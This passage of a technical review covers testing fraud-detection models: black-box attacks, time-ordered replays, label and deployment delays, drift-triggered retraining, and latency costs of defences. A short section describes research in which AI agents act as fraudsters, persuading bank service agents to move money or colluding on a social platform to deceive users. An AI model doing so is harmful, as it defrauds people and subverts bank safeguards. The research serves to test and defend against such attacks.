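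Gradients may not be essential to these attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without them could follow much the same strategy as a gradient attack by trying random changes and keeping the best. The competition results are consistent with this, since a search without gradients reduced the original network's AUC to 0.396, compared with 0.334 for the gradient attack. But that search tried 1,000 candidates at each of ten steps, so it needed about 10,000 scores for one client. A thief gets only a yes or no for each payment and may lose the card, so the limit on feedback protects the bank far more than the thief's lack of gradients does.

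Lunghi and colleagues warn that a bank that overestimates the threat will accept a less accurate model, which will raise more false alarms and miss more ordinary frauds every day. The bank may get little protection against realistic attacks in return. *On the empirical effectiveness of unrealistic adversarial hardening* (2023) found that training on unrealistic attacks sometimes worked as well as training on realistic ones and sometimes helped only a little, depending on the application.

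Tests against an attacker who sees only acceptances and refusals seem the better basis for choosing a payment model's defence. A white-box test is still worth running to estimate the damage a leak of the model would cause.

### AI agents in the fraudster's role

FRAUD-RLA learns to choose a few numbers, but an AI agent can also talk, and may persuade a bank's staff or software to remove an obstacle. Pai and Xian (2026) built a test of this called *FraudBench*, which is unrelated to Zeng and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. One language model plays a caller trying to defraud a fictional bank, and another plays the bank's customer-service agent, which can consult 698 internal documents and use 17 tools. These tools let it unfreeze cards, change contact details and transfer money.

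In some of the 107 scenarios, the caller first fails or admits something incriminating, then makes a request that would be acceptable from anyone else. For example, a caller mentions that the money in an account is another party's payroll and later asks for a routine transfer between accounts with the same owner. The agent has to remember the earlier remark. Four agents handled 49% to 65% of the scenarios safely. Their most common weaknesses were in scenarios involving money mules, who move stolen funds through their own accounts, and customers who make false claims about their own transactions.

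Each agent went through the scenarios only once, so chance could move each percentage by about nine points in either direction. Not all the failures are thefts, because the grading is strict. An agent can also fail by refusing a request without recognising the fraud, or by giving the wrong reason when it passes the case to a human. On the other hand, the caller follows a human-written plan for each scenario. It can change tactics during a call, but it doesn't learn from earlier calls, whereas FRAUD-RLA learns from earlier payments. A caller that learned between calls might succeed more often.

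*When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) gives its fraudsters more freedom. It simulates a social platform with one malicious agent for every ten ordinary users. The malicious agents can recognise their accomplices' posts, and their only instruction is to deceive as many people as possible into transferring money. In this kind of fraud, the account holder makes the payment, perhaps from their usual device. Lunghi and colleagues' threat model doesn't cover this case, because their thief has to work around a stranger's history, whereas here the victim's own history helps the payment look genuine.

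## Tests that replay transactions in time order

In FRAUD-RLA, a simulated thief made thousands of attempts against a fixed model at a bank whose customers never changed their habits. A replay test accounts for changes over time. The tester picks a date in a bank's past records, trains a model on what the bank knew by then, and uses it to score the payments that came next. The tester then moves the date forward and repeats the process.

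### How a random split lets a model learn from the future

Distribution drift is a change over time in the data a model meets. Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, split the probability of a record with features $X$ and label $y$ at time $t$ into two factors:

$$P_t(X, y) = P_t(X)\,P_t(y \mid X)$$

$P_t(X)$ changes when, for example, a bank takes on a new type of client. The payments look different, but a payment with given features is as likely to be fraudulent as before, so the model may still work. $P_t(y \mid X)$ changes when payments with the same features become more or less likely to be fraudulent. If thieves discover that small payments to a parking app go unchecked, those payments become riskier than they were in the training data. Often both factors change together. A bank can notice new kinds of payment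 the same day, but it learns that an old kind has become riskier only when the labels arrive.

A random split hides this problem. Suppose a gang makes ten fraudulent parking payments in March, and a tester randomly assigns 80% of the year's records to the training set. If one of the ten lands in the test set, the chance that none of the other nine is in the training set is $0.2^9$, about one in two million, so the model has almost certainly been trained on the same trick. A live model would have had no examples of it when the first payment arrived.

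*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on software that detects malicious Android apps. It tested two published detectors using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malicious. The table gives the detectors' F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall).

| How the tester chose the data | Linear model | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.91 | 0.83 |
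| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Training on earlier apps, testing on later ones | 0.58 | 0.32 |

In realistic time order, the linear model lost more than a third of its score and the random forest lost about 60%. Taking harmless and malicious apps from different periods also inflated the scores, because a detector can then learn to recognise the period instead of the malware. A bank would make the same mistake if it mixed frauds from 2023 with genuine payments from 2025.

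Pendlebury and colleagues drew three rules from these findings. Every training record must be older than every test record. Within each test period, the harmful and harmless cases must come from the same dates. The share of harmful cases in the test must match their share in real use. Breaking the last rule can hide the decline completely. When 90% of the apps in both training and test were malicious, the random forest scored 0.96, compared with 0.32 earlier in the same time order. A detector that flagged every app would have scored 0.95. Fraud researchers who test on data that is half fraudulent run a similar risk.

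To compare detectors over a long period, Pendlebury and colleagues average the score across $N$ time slots, usually months:

$$\text{average} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_{N-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}s_N}{N-1}$$

Here $s_k$ is the score in slot $k$, and the first and last slots count half as much as the others. Over 24 months, a neural network averaged 0.64, the linear model 0.58 and the random forest 0.32. The random forest would have ranked first on the scores in the original papers. The average doesn't show that the linear model was better than the neural network for the first few months. A detector with monthly scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 has the same average as one that scores 0.6 throughout, but a bank that replaces its model every month would want the first.

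Malware and card fraud change at different speeds, so the size of these losses is a poor guide to what banks would see. The rules still apply to banks, but they don't account for the wait for labels. Antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, yet the test trained on apps up to December 2014 and began scoring in January 2015, when an analyst would not have had all those labels. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

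### Labels that arrive late or never

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018) replayed more than 75 million online card payments and included the delay before labels arrive. Some of the same researchers had released the 2013 card data, a small part of these records.

They assumed that investigators can check 100 cards a day. At the end of each day, the bank learns which recent payments on those cards were fraudulent. It also receives labels for all the payments made a fixed number of days earlier, seven in the main test. It treats any of these payments that no customer has disputed as genuine.

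A comparison between two models shows the effect of the week's wait for labels. One trained on every payment from the most recent seven days, which no real bank could do because it would need all the labels immediately. The other trained on eight days of payments that were already a week old. The model with newer data did better on every measure, including the share of the 100 checked cards that were actually fraudulent. The two models had similar amounts of data, so the age of the data probably explains the difference.

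Investigators' findings arrive sooner but cover few payments. A model trained only on them found more fraudulent cards among its top 100 than a model trained on the late labels, but it had by far the worst AUC. It had learned to separate frauds from payments that merely look suspicious, which is the task at the top of the list, and it ranked ordinary payments poorly. A tester who looked only at AUC would have rejected it. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues got more precise alerts by training a separate model on each kind of label and averaging their fraud probabilities than by pooling the labels. They also joined non-consecutive months to create sudden changes. After the join, the averaged model lost 7.7% of its precision on checked cards, compared with 12.5% for the model trained only on late labels.

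These early labels are also selective, because investigators look where the current model points. The standard correction gives each labelled payment a weight:

$$w = \frac{P(s=1)}{P(s=1 \mid x, y)}$$

where $s=1$ means that an investigator checked the payment. Payments that were unlikely to get checked count for more, to make up for the many similar ones that nobody looked at. The correction did not help here. The chance of a check rises with the fraud score, so the formula gave the least weight to the payments most likely to be fraudulent. In a control experiment, where the labelled payments were a random selection of those above €500, the same correction worked.

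Some labels never arrive. When a rule blocks a payment, the payment does not enter the bank's database of authorised payments, and if the cardholder never hears of it, nobody establishes whether it was fraud. This can distort a comparison between an old model and a defended one. Suppose the old model refused 100 payments, 60 fraudulent and 40 genuine. If the bank records all 100 as frauds, the old model appears to have made no mistakes, and a defended model that rightly accepts the 40 genuine payments appears to miss 40 frauds. If the bank leaves out all 100, a defended model that would have accepted the 60 frauds looks as safe as the old one. The bank can find out which suspicious payments are genuine only by letting some of them through.

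The old system also affects which frauds are recorded. Once investigators find a fraud, they block the card, so the records do not contain the payments the thief would have made next. A new model that missed the same fraud would have allowed those payments, but a replay omits them. A replay also includes later payments by a thief that would never have happened if the new model had caught the first one. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues kept such payments because frauds were already scarce, but removed the card number from the model's inputs so that the model could not simply memorise stolen cards.

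Precision can change over time without drift. In the study's replay, it peaked in February 2015 because that month had the most fraudulent cards to find. The study corrects for this by dividing each day's precision by the highest precision possible that day. For example, if 40 of the 100 cards checked are fraudulent, the precision is 0.4. If there were only 50 fraudulent cards that day, the highest possible precision was 0.5, so the corrected score is 0.8.

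### The wait for a new model

In Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' replay, a retrained model goes into use the next day. Many banks take much longer to approve one. At BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, labels typically take 10 days to arrive, and a new model takes another 28 days to pass quality checks and manual approval. Simonetto and colleagues replayed 1,093,587 of the bank's transactions, covering 5.6 years, to measure the effect of these delays.

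Their rules keep track of what each model could have known. If the labelling delay is $\delta_l$, a model trained on day $t_k$ can learn only from transactions that arrived by day $t_k - \delta_l$. If the deployment delay is $\delta_d$, a transaction on day $t_i$ gets its score from the model trained on day

$$t^{*} = \max\{t_k \in \text{sched} : t_k + \delta_d \le t_i\}$$

where "sched" is the list of training days. In words, the newest approved model does the scoring. Suppose the bank retrains on days 30, 60 and 90. A payment on day 100 meets the model from day 60, because the model from day 90 goes live only on day 118. The model from day 60 has labels only for payments up to day 50. On day 117, its last day in use, the newest payment it learned from is 67 days old.

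Simonetto and colleagues trained a random forest on the first 400,000 transactions and replayed the rest. They compared retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining triggered by 15 drift detectors, which are statistical tests for changes in the inputs, the model's errors or its uncertainty. They scored performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures the agreement between predictions and labels. It is 1 for a perfect model and about 0 for guessing.

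Without the delays, the best schedule scored 0.5909. With them, the best schedule scored 0.5871. The gap of 0.0038 is well under 1% of either score, yet Simonetto and colleagues report that ignoring the delays overestimates the detectors' ability to limit the decline by up to 39.86%. That percentage makes sense only as a share of the gain over never retraining. If the model scores $B$ when the bank never retrains it, then

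$$\frac{0.5909 - B}{0.5871 - B} = 1.3986$$

which gives $B \approx 0.5776$. Simonetto and colleagues do not print this score, but it lies near the bottom of the scale on their charts, so this is probably how they calculated the percentage. Retraining would then have gained 0.0133 without the delays and 0.0095 with them. By their estimate, 0.01 of MCC corresponds to about 3,000 transactions, so the delays affected roughly 1,100 of the 694,000 transactions in the test. Each score is also the best of many settings, picked after the results were in, so even this small gap is uncertain.

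The choice of the random forest's settings before the replay mattered more than all the retraining. The bank had chosen them with a validation method that ignored time order. When Simonetto and colleagues chose them on time-ordered splits instead, the MCC rose from 0.5678 to 0.5887, with retraining every 20,000 transactions and no delays. A more thorough search may account for part of the improvement.

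The delays changed the methods' ranking more clearly than their scores. In the table, a setting is efficient if no other setting scored higher with the same number of retrainings or fewer. The last two columns show how many of the settings that were efficient under the bank's delays stayed efficient when the deployment delay changed. ADWIN and KSWIN each had two versions, and the table gives the one labelled CE.

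| Method | Watches | Efficient settings, no delays | With the bank's delays | Still efficient at 14 days' deployment | Still efficient at 56 days' deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timetable | nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Divergence | inputs | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| HDDM-W | errors | 2 | 17 | 1 | 16 |
| HDDM-A | errors | 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| ADWIN | errors | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| KSWIN | errors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

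The counts partly reflect how many settings of each detector the search tried, so HDDM-W's count of 17 does not mean that it is far better than the rest. But a bank that picked KSWIN from a test without delays would have a method that is no longer efficient once the delays apply. The fixed timetable performed well at every delay, which helps a bank that cannot predict how long approval will take.

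HDDM-W had the best score with the delays and used 32 retrainings, compared with 136 for the best timetable. This matters to the bank because approving a model takes far more resources than training it. In this test, though, a detector that monitors errors pauses after triggering a retraining until the new model goes live, so it can trigger at most one every 38 days. At the bank's average volume, the replay lasted about three and a half years, enough for roughly 34 retrainings, so HDDM-W was retraining almost as often as the test allowed.

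On an electricity-price dataset, no retraining schedule did better than leaving the original model unchanged when the bank's delays applied. Retraining more often is therefore not always safer, because the new model can also be out of date by the time it goes live.

The data came from a real bank, but Simonetto and colleagues did not have access to its live model and built a similar one from its instructions. The labels record whether a transaction was accepted or refused, not whether it was fraudulent. The test had no attacker, so the small effect of the delays reflects ordinary drift and may greatly understate the effect when an attacker changes tactics on purpose.

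A replay can leak future information even when the records are in time order. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, replayed 1.35 million loans one year at a time. A model trained once on loans from before 2010 had an average AUC of 0.608 over the next nine years. Retraining every year raised this to 0.661. A rule that responded to drift reached 0.641 with one retraining and two recalibrations, which adjust the probabilities without changing the model.

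The rule may be less efficient in practice than it looks, because Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds from the drift they had measured over the same nine years, which a lender in 2010 could not have done. They also assume that the lender knows each year's defaults before the next year begins. But a three-year loan issued in December 2014 may default in 2017, and a model trained in January 2015 could not have learned from that default.

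### A thief who changes method every two weeks

Suppose a thief switches to a new method every 14 days, starting with method A on day 0. Suppose also that the bank has the same delays as BGL BNP Paribas but retrains every day, which is the most favourable case. The live model's newest training data is then always 38 days old.

| Days | Method in use | Newest method the live model has learned from |
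|---|---|---|
| 0–13 | A | none |
| 14–27 | B | none |
| 28–37 | C | none |
| 38–41 | C | A |
| 42–51 | D | A |
| 52–55 | D | B |
| 56–65 | E | B |

The model never learns to detect a method while the thief is using it. Faster approval alone would hardly help. If deployment took seven days instead of 28, the total delay would be 17 days, which is still too long. If it took three, a new model would go live on day 13, trained on only the first day of method A, and the thief would switch methods the next day.

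Faster labels would help more. If investigators labelled a fraud within a day and the bank deployed the new model a day later, it would have 12 days to catch method A. But investigators check only the transactions that the current model flags, and the thief chose the new method to avoid being flagged, so the first labels may have to come from customers reading their statements.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe how investigators write new rules when they discover a new kind of fraud, which doesn't require retraining a model. A replay of the model alone therefore understates how quickly a bank can respond. It can also understate how quickly thieves can act, because they don't have to wait for a fortnight to end before trying again. In the cluster of evasive payers in *TRIDENT-Seq*, the median wait before another attempt was under five minutes.

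A defence such as adversarial training could help most during these 38 days, because it might stop a method that the bank has no examples of. To measure this, a tester would have to train the defended model on records up to a certain date, then count how many frauds it catches that use methods first seen after that date. A single score for the whole replay would mix these frauds with familiar ones that any recent model would catch.

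Two papers from 2026 consider what else a bank could do while it waits. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, prove that the best policy for passing cases to human reviewers sends more when the model becomes less reliable and fewer when the queue grows. These aims conflict during an attack. If investigators can check 100 cases a day and the bank starts sending them 130, the backlog after 28 days is 840 cases, more than eight days' work. Wang and Rachev also show that beyond a certain combination of traffic and unreliability, no policy can keep the system both safe and stable.

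Wang and Rachev assume that the bank knows how unreliable its model has become, but with labels 10 days late, it usually doesn't. They also treat the model's decline as random, whereas a thief might attack when the queue is longest. They present no data from a working system, so their result is more useful for identifying the limit than for estimating where a particular bank would reach it.

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, deal with the missing knowledge directly. Their system requests labels for a small random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper limit on the current error rate:

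$$U_t(\delta) = \widehat{R}_t + \mathrm{rad}(n_t, \delta)$$

$\widehat{R}_t$ is the error rate in the sample, and the margin $\mathrm{rad}$ shrinks as the number of labels $n_t$ grows. The true error rate stays below the limit throughout with probability at least $1-\delta$. While the limit is below a chosen threshold, the system continues with lightweight adjustments. When the limit rises above the threshold, the system hands cases to people and prepares to retrain or to restore an earlier model.

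Lamaakal and colleagues report almost no safety violations, but they tested on images and artificial data. Fraud is a harder case because it is so rare. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, a random sample of 1,000 payments contains about two frauds, so the error rate could stay low even if a new method evaded the model every time. Sampling more heavily among payments with high fraud scores would find more frauds per label, but successful evasions have low scores. Investigators would also have to phone many customers about ordinary purchases, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect they would ignore such requests.

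### Attacks in calm and stressed periods

Tests that follow a defended fraud model for months seem to be very rare. Melo and colleagues tested their defended model on six weeks of payments that came after the training data. Biarese simulated eight weeks of attacks with regular retraining, but tested no defence. A month-by-month comparison of a defended and an undefended model on a bank's real traffic, with realistic delays, would be much more informative than either study.

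*Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025) tests whether the same attack does more damage when markets are under stress. Baviskar grouped Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015 by the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to swing. Loans from days with a VIX below 15 were classed as calm, and those from days above 20 as stressed. Baviskar trained a separate set of decision trees for each group and attacked 2,000 test loans from each, using PGD with a budget of 0.1.

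| | Calm | Stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 166,027 | 100,976 |
| Default rate | 17.4% | 18.2% |
| AUC without attack | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| AUC under attack | 0.9554 | 0.9123 |
| Fall in AUC | 0.0446 | 0.0877 |
| Fall in accuracy, percentage points | 40.45 | 38.15 |
| Rise in expected loss | 212.5% | 197.8% |

Baviskar's main result is that the attack reduced AUC almost twice as much in the stressed period as in the calm one (0.0877 against 0.0446, a ratio of 1.97). By accuracy and expected loss, however, the attack did slightly more damage in the calm period.

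The perfect AUC is the most serious problem. Nobody can predict loan defaults perfectly at the time of application. Rahman and Tabassum got 0.61 to 0.66 from ten ordinary facts about the borrower and the loan, and Baviskar's other study got 0.735. A score of 1.0000 strongly suggests that the inputs included something recorded after the lender granted the loan, such as the amount repaid. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy found this mistake in many prepared versions of this data. Baviskar attributes the score to highly separable features but does not list them. If the model did rely on repayment records, the attack mostly altered information that did not exist when the borrower applied, and the ratio can't be used to draw conclusions about dishonest applicants.

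Even with clean data, this design would not show how a model trained in calm times performs in a crisis, which is what a bank wants to know. Each model was trained and tested on a random split of loans from the same kind of period, so neither was tested under changed conditions. The two models were also trained on different amounts of data, and either that or chance differences in training could make one more fragile. Conditions for borrowers were not very different between the periods, as the default rates show.

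The attack may also have missed most of the harmful changes. Decision trees lack gradients, so Baviskar estimated them by changing each feature by 0.0001 and observing the score. A tree's output changes only when a feature crosses one of its thresholds, and a step that small usually crosses none. The ratio may therefore depend on how close the test loans happened to lie to each model's thresholds.

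With 2,000 test loans per period, chance in which loans were sampled is unlikely to explain the whole difference in AUC. A rough calculation from the numbers of defaulters puts the ratio between 1.3 and 3. That range covers only the sampling of test loans, not variation from retraining the models.

Baviskar also reports that the attack raised the share of missed defaulters nearly three times as much in the stressed period as in the calm one. This is about 15 extra missed defaulters compared with 5, too few to support a precise ratio. The thresholds in this part of the study cannot be as described. One supposedly flags the riskiest 10% of loans and misses only 2.9% of defaulters in the calm period. But 17.4% of borrowers in that period defaulted, so flagging 10% of loans must miss at least 42% of defaulters. The middle threshold supposedly flags the riskiest half of the loans, but the results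 without an attack agree with the reported accuracy if it was a default probability of 0.5 instead. Baviskar may therefore have mislabelled all the thresholds.

*Mitigating Model Drift in Developing Economies using Synthetic Data and Outliers* (Varshavskiy, Boboeva and colleagues, 2025) used a better design for a similar question. The researchers trained models for lenders in Tajikistan, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan on loans from before a trade or armed conflict, then tested them on loans from before and after it. They found that adding artificial extreme cases to the training data generally made the models more stable. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the summary results are the best of 64 experiments on each dataset, and most of the researchers work for zypl.ai, whose staff developed the program that generates those cases. They studied economic shocks rather than attacks, but a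 tester could attack the same model on the loans from before and after the shock and compare the damage.

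## Measurements of speed and behaviour under load

A replay can present payments in their true order and still give the model unlimited time to score each one. In live use, a defence that slows the model may make it miss the deadline for scoring a payment.

### How long a decision may take

Visa's rules for member banks (2024) require a bank to answer a payment request from a shop within 10 seconds, or within 5 seconds in Europe. In the United States, the bank's average response time in each calendar month must also be no more than 5 seconds. If an answer is late, Visa decides on the bank's behalf, a service called stand-in processing. Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) contain a similar arrangement.

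The ten seconds allowed for an instant transfer in euros must cover several steps. *A Feature Engineering Approach for Business Impact-Oriented Failure Detection* (Porcelli, 2025), written from within the Bank of Italy, describes them. The payer's bank reserves the money and sends the order to a settlement system, which forwards it to the payee's bank. That bank runs its own checks and sends its answer back by the same route. TIPS, one of Europe's two settlement systems for these transfers, has to settle each payment within 5 seconds. A technical document from the ECB, the euro area's central bank, replaces intermediate limits of 10, 20 and 25 seconds with limits of 5, 7 and 9 seconds from October 2025. According to slides from the European Payments Council, which runs the scheme, the clock starts when the payer's bank receives the order.

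Automated orders have no comparable deadline, but a forecast loses its value as the market moves. The small trading model of Goldblum and colleagues receives a new snapshot of the order book every 10 milliseconds. If it makes a forecast from every snapshot and a defence raises the time per forecast to 12 milliseconds, then after one minute it will have processed only 50 seconds of data. The model forecasts ten seconds ahead, so by then its forecasts will be for the present.

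The card networks' time limits cover the bank's whole response, and the bank decides how much of that time to give its fraud model. Visa's *Risk Essentials* reports that Visa's own fraud model evaluates more than 500 attributes of a payment in about a millisecond, a ten-thousandth of the 10-second limit. Visa then passes the score to the cardholder's bank. The millisecond is a marketing figure and may be an average, and a bank's own model may well be slower. Even so, the limit seems to leave plenty of time to run most defences on a single payment.

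The number of transactions is a tighter constraint. A case study from Visa (2024) reports 65,000 scored transactions a second. The average number in progress is the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one takes, so at one millisecond each, Visa's system would be working on 65 transactions at once. If a defence tripled that time, the system would have 195 in progress and need about three times the computing capacity.

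### What each defence adds

The table assumes that a fraud model takes one millisecond to score a payment and that every extra model takes the same.

| Defence | Extra work for each payment | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, model of the same size | none | 1 ms |
| Clipping extreme values | two comparisons per feature | just over 1 ms |
| Attack detector | one more model | 2 ms |
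| Ensemble of three models, run in turn | two more models | 3 ms |
| Ensemble of three models, run at the same time | two more models on other processors | just over 1 ms |
| Randomised smoothing with 1,000 noisy copies | 999 more passes | 1 s |

Adversarial training leaves prediction speed unchanged only if the model stays the same size. Continuing to train a boosted tree model, as Melo and colleagues did, normally adds trees, and each tree takes time to run. Adversarial training also slows retraining. A neural network trained with ten steps of PGD for every ordinary training step needs roughly eleven times the computation. Alessi and Fugini (2025), in *An Adaptive Machine Learning Framework for Real-Time Financial Fraud Detection*, generate their training attacks with HopSkipJump, which succeeded in only 3% to 5% of attempts. They aim these attacks at the latest version of the model, so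 a bank would have to generate new ones each time it retrained.

Running an ensemble's models in parallel saves less time than the table suggests, because the system has to wait for the slowest one. If each of three models is slow on 1% of payments, independently of the others, at least one is slow on about 3%.

The cost of randomised smoothing depends on how large a guarantee the bank wants. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the model gives the same answer for all $n$ noisy copies of a payment. With 99.9% confidence, the answer then stays the same for any change up to the size

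$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\left(0.001^{1/n}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. This gives $1.50\sigma$ for 100 copies, $2.46\sigma$ for 1,000 and $3.20\sigma$ for 10,000. A hundred times as much computation therefore little more than doubles the guarantee, and 10,000 passes of a millisecond each would take up Visa's whole 10 seconds. Hardware that scores many copies at once would shorten the wait, but the bank would still have to pay for the computation.

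Engineered features take time too, because the system has to look up the card's history. Alessi and Fugini's design fetches stored data while it scores a payment and calls outside services for more information about the risk. A tester who times only the model leaves out these waits. The design saves work by applying fixed rules that reject obvious violations before the slower steps begin.

A bank can avoid some lookups by calculating features in advance, but the features are then out of date. Among the evasive payers in *TRIDENT-Seq*, the median wait before a retry was 4.8 minutes. If a bank updated its counts once an hour, a retry after that wait would come before the next update 92% of the time, so the counts would not include the previous attempt. A replay that calculates every feature up to the last second would give the model information that the live system doesn't have.

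### Queues and the slowest answers

An average can hide the answers that miss the deadline. Suppose a bank answers 99 payments in 20 milliseconds each and the hundredth in 12 seconds. The average is 140 milliseconds, far below Visa's American limit, but one customer in a hundred gets a decision from the stand-in service. Engineers therefore usually report the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of answers arrive.

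The slowest 1% of transactions matters contractually in Europe. Mastercard classes a European bank's performance as substandard if more than 1% of its transactions fail in two months out of any six. Timeouts, outages and malfunctions all count as failures, and the bank may have to pay $15,000 for a first offence. If a bank's 99th percentile response time is exactly at the time limit, timeouts alone use up the 1% allowance, leaving no room for outages or malfunctions.

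A slower model also makes payments wait for one another. If payments arrive at random and a single server scores them one at a time, the average response time is

$$W = \frac{s}{1 - \lambda s}$$

where $s$ is the average time to score one payment and $\lambda$ is the number that arrive per second. The formula assumes that scoring times also vary at random, following an exponential distribution. The 99th percentile is then about 4.6 times the average. The table gives the results for 100 payments a second.

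| Time to score one payment | Share of time the server is busy | Average response | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 40% | 6.7 ms | 31 ms |
| 6 ms | 60% | 15 ms | 69 ms |
| 8 ms | 80% | 40 ms | 184 ms |
| 9 ms | 90% | 90 ms | 414 ms |
| 10 ms | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Suppose payments arrive at random at an average of 100 per second, and one server scores them in exponentially distributed times. A defence that doubles the average scoring time from 4 to 8 milliseconds then raises the average response time sixfold, from 6.7 to 40 milliseconds, because payments wait longer in the queue. A second server taking payments from the same queue would bring the average down to 9.5 milliseconds, so a bank can usually solve the problem by buying hardware.

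All the finite times in the table are far below 10 seconds, so a test at this load would find no timeouts. The risk comes at peak times. At 8 milliseconds per payment, the server can handle 125 payments a second. If 150 a second arrive during a sale, the queue grows by 25 payments every second, and the wait for a new payment grows by 0.2 seconds. The wait reaches Visa's European limit after 25 seconds and the limit elsewhere after 50. The undefended model takes 4 milliseconds per payment, so it could handle 250 a second and would keep up.

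The system may not recover as soon as the peak ends. If the peak lasts 50 seconds, 1,250 payments are waiting, and with new payments arriving at the normal rate of 100 a second, the server needs another 50 seconds to clear them. Unless the software discards expired requests, it spends some of that time scoring payments that the stand-in service has already decided.

### What happens when the model is late

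The stand-in service works without the bank's model, so it lacks any defence built into that model. Mastercard requires the service to verify the security codes of magnetic-stripe, contactless and chip cards, and the results of Mastercard's own identity check for online payments. These checks help establish that the card or customer is genuine, but they don't replace a model of how the customer normally spends.

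Under Mastercard's rules, the bank is liable for every payment that stand-in processing approves. It can't avoid this liability by making the service refuse every payment, because it must set the spending limits at or above Mastercard's defaults. Banks in the European Economic Area and the UK may use another back-up service, but that service must also be able to approve payments.

Some fallbacks use AI rather than a simple set of rules. Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing* describes one such version of Visa's service. This version may catch some of the frauds that the bank's model would have caught, but a robustness score for the bank's model doesn't measure how many.

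To account for the fallback, a tester can calculate the share of frauds caught by the whole system:

$$R = (1-q)\,R_{\text{model}} + q\,R_{\text{fallback}}$$

Here $q$ is the share of frauds for which the model responds too late. Suppose that under attack a defended model catches 70% of frauds, an undefended model 60% and the fallback 20%. If the undefended model is never late, the defence helps only if $q$ is below 20%. A bank might stay well below that over a month but exceed it during a holiday rush, when thieves may be especially active. A monthly figure would not show this, so $q$ needs to be measured at the busiest times.

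A bank can estimate $q$ from its own records. The payment processor Fiserv's *Stand-in Details* lists response codes that mark certain payments as handled by stand-in processing. A tester could match such codes with later fraud reports to count the frauds that the model had no chance to stop.

A late fraud check affects instant transfers differently from card payments. The European Payments Council's rules require the payer's bank to restore the money to the payer's account if no confirmation arrives within 10 seconds. A slow fraud check therefore stops both fraudulent and genuine transfers. A tester should count the genuine instant transfers that fail because of timeouts, as well as the card frauds that get through because of them.

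### The lack of published measurements

Most papers on the robustness of financial models don't report the defended model's response times, let alone the 99th percentile or the hardware and load used. Zeng and colleagues report running times in FraudBench, but only for the attacks. These times help testers plan experiments, but a bank can't use them to predict how quickly a defended model would respond to a customer.

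Alessi and Fugini's system is closer to what a bank would need to test. It is designed to work in real time and combines adversarial training with a step that adds noise to the features and rounds them before scoring. That step takes very little computation, but an attacker can easily get past such a defence, as the toy example of rounding showed. Their experiment processed 50,000 transactions in sequence, with labels that arrived late. This is a reasonable way to test how the models learn, but a test of speed would need new payments to keep arriving while earlier ones were still waiting.

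Without published figures, a bank has to take its own measurements with and without the defence, on the same hardware and at the same load. It also needs to know which step causes a delay. Porcelli's method for TIPS calculates the time between consecutive messages about the same payment, which lets operators distinguish a delay inside the settlement system from one at a bank. Similarly, a tester could record the time before and after each of the history lookup, the model and the final rules.

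### Building a realistic load

The simplest speed test sends requests at a steady rate, which can miss delays from queueing. If a payment arrives exactly every 10 milliseconds and each takes exactly 8 milliseconds to score, none waits, and every answer takes 8 milliseconds. With the random arrivals and scoring times in the earlier example, the average response time was 40 milliseconds. A test program that waits for each answer before sending the next request can also miss these delays, because it slows down whenever the model does.

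In *Deriving a Realistic Workload Model to Simulate High-Volume Financial Data Feeds*, Sladojević, Frischbier and colleagues (2022) built a more realistic load from the records of Infront, a European supplier of market data. Infront processes about 40 billion price updates and other events a day, or 463,000 a second on average, with peaks above two million a second. Testing a trading model only at the average rate would not show how it behaves at peaks more than four times as high.

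Their program starts with a curve of how busy an exchange is over the day, which has one spike near the opening and another near the close. The tester sets the opening time, the length of the day and the highest rate. The program then draws the gap between one event and the next at random. If events arrive at an average rate $r$, the chance that the next one comes within a time $t$ is

$$P(\text{gap} \le t) = 1 - e^{-rt}$$

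At 200 events a second, the average gap between events is 5 milliseconds, but 18% of gaps are shorter than one millisecond. A model that keeps up with the average rate still has to handle these bursts.

The program also assigns each event to a share or other instrument. A few instruments are far busier than the rest, so the program divides them into four groups that each produce a quarter of the events, with very few instruments in the first group and a great many in the last. A test that gave every instrument equal traffic would miss the overload on whichever machine handles the busiest ones. The program can also drop some events and delay others, so that updates about different instruments arrive out of order.

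Sladojević and colleagues compared the results with a week of real data from Frankfurt, Amsterdam and Paris, comprising 289 million events. The busiest 2.5% of instruments produced 35% of the events, roughly as the model predicts, but moderately busy instruments had more traffic than it predicts. The daily curves also looked similar, though the researchers judged this by eye. They set the height of each curve from the same week's data, so the comparison tests only the shape.

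The model probably understates the load at the busiest moments. It averages activity over ten-minute periods and treats each event as independent of the last, whereas news can set off trading in many shares within the same second. It also generates the timing of events without realistic prices, so testers can use it to measure a defended model's speed but not to test its forecasts. A tester who wants to do both could replay a recorded order book with its original timestamps, then run it at two or three times the original speed to find where the defended model falls behind.

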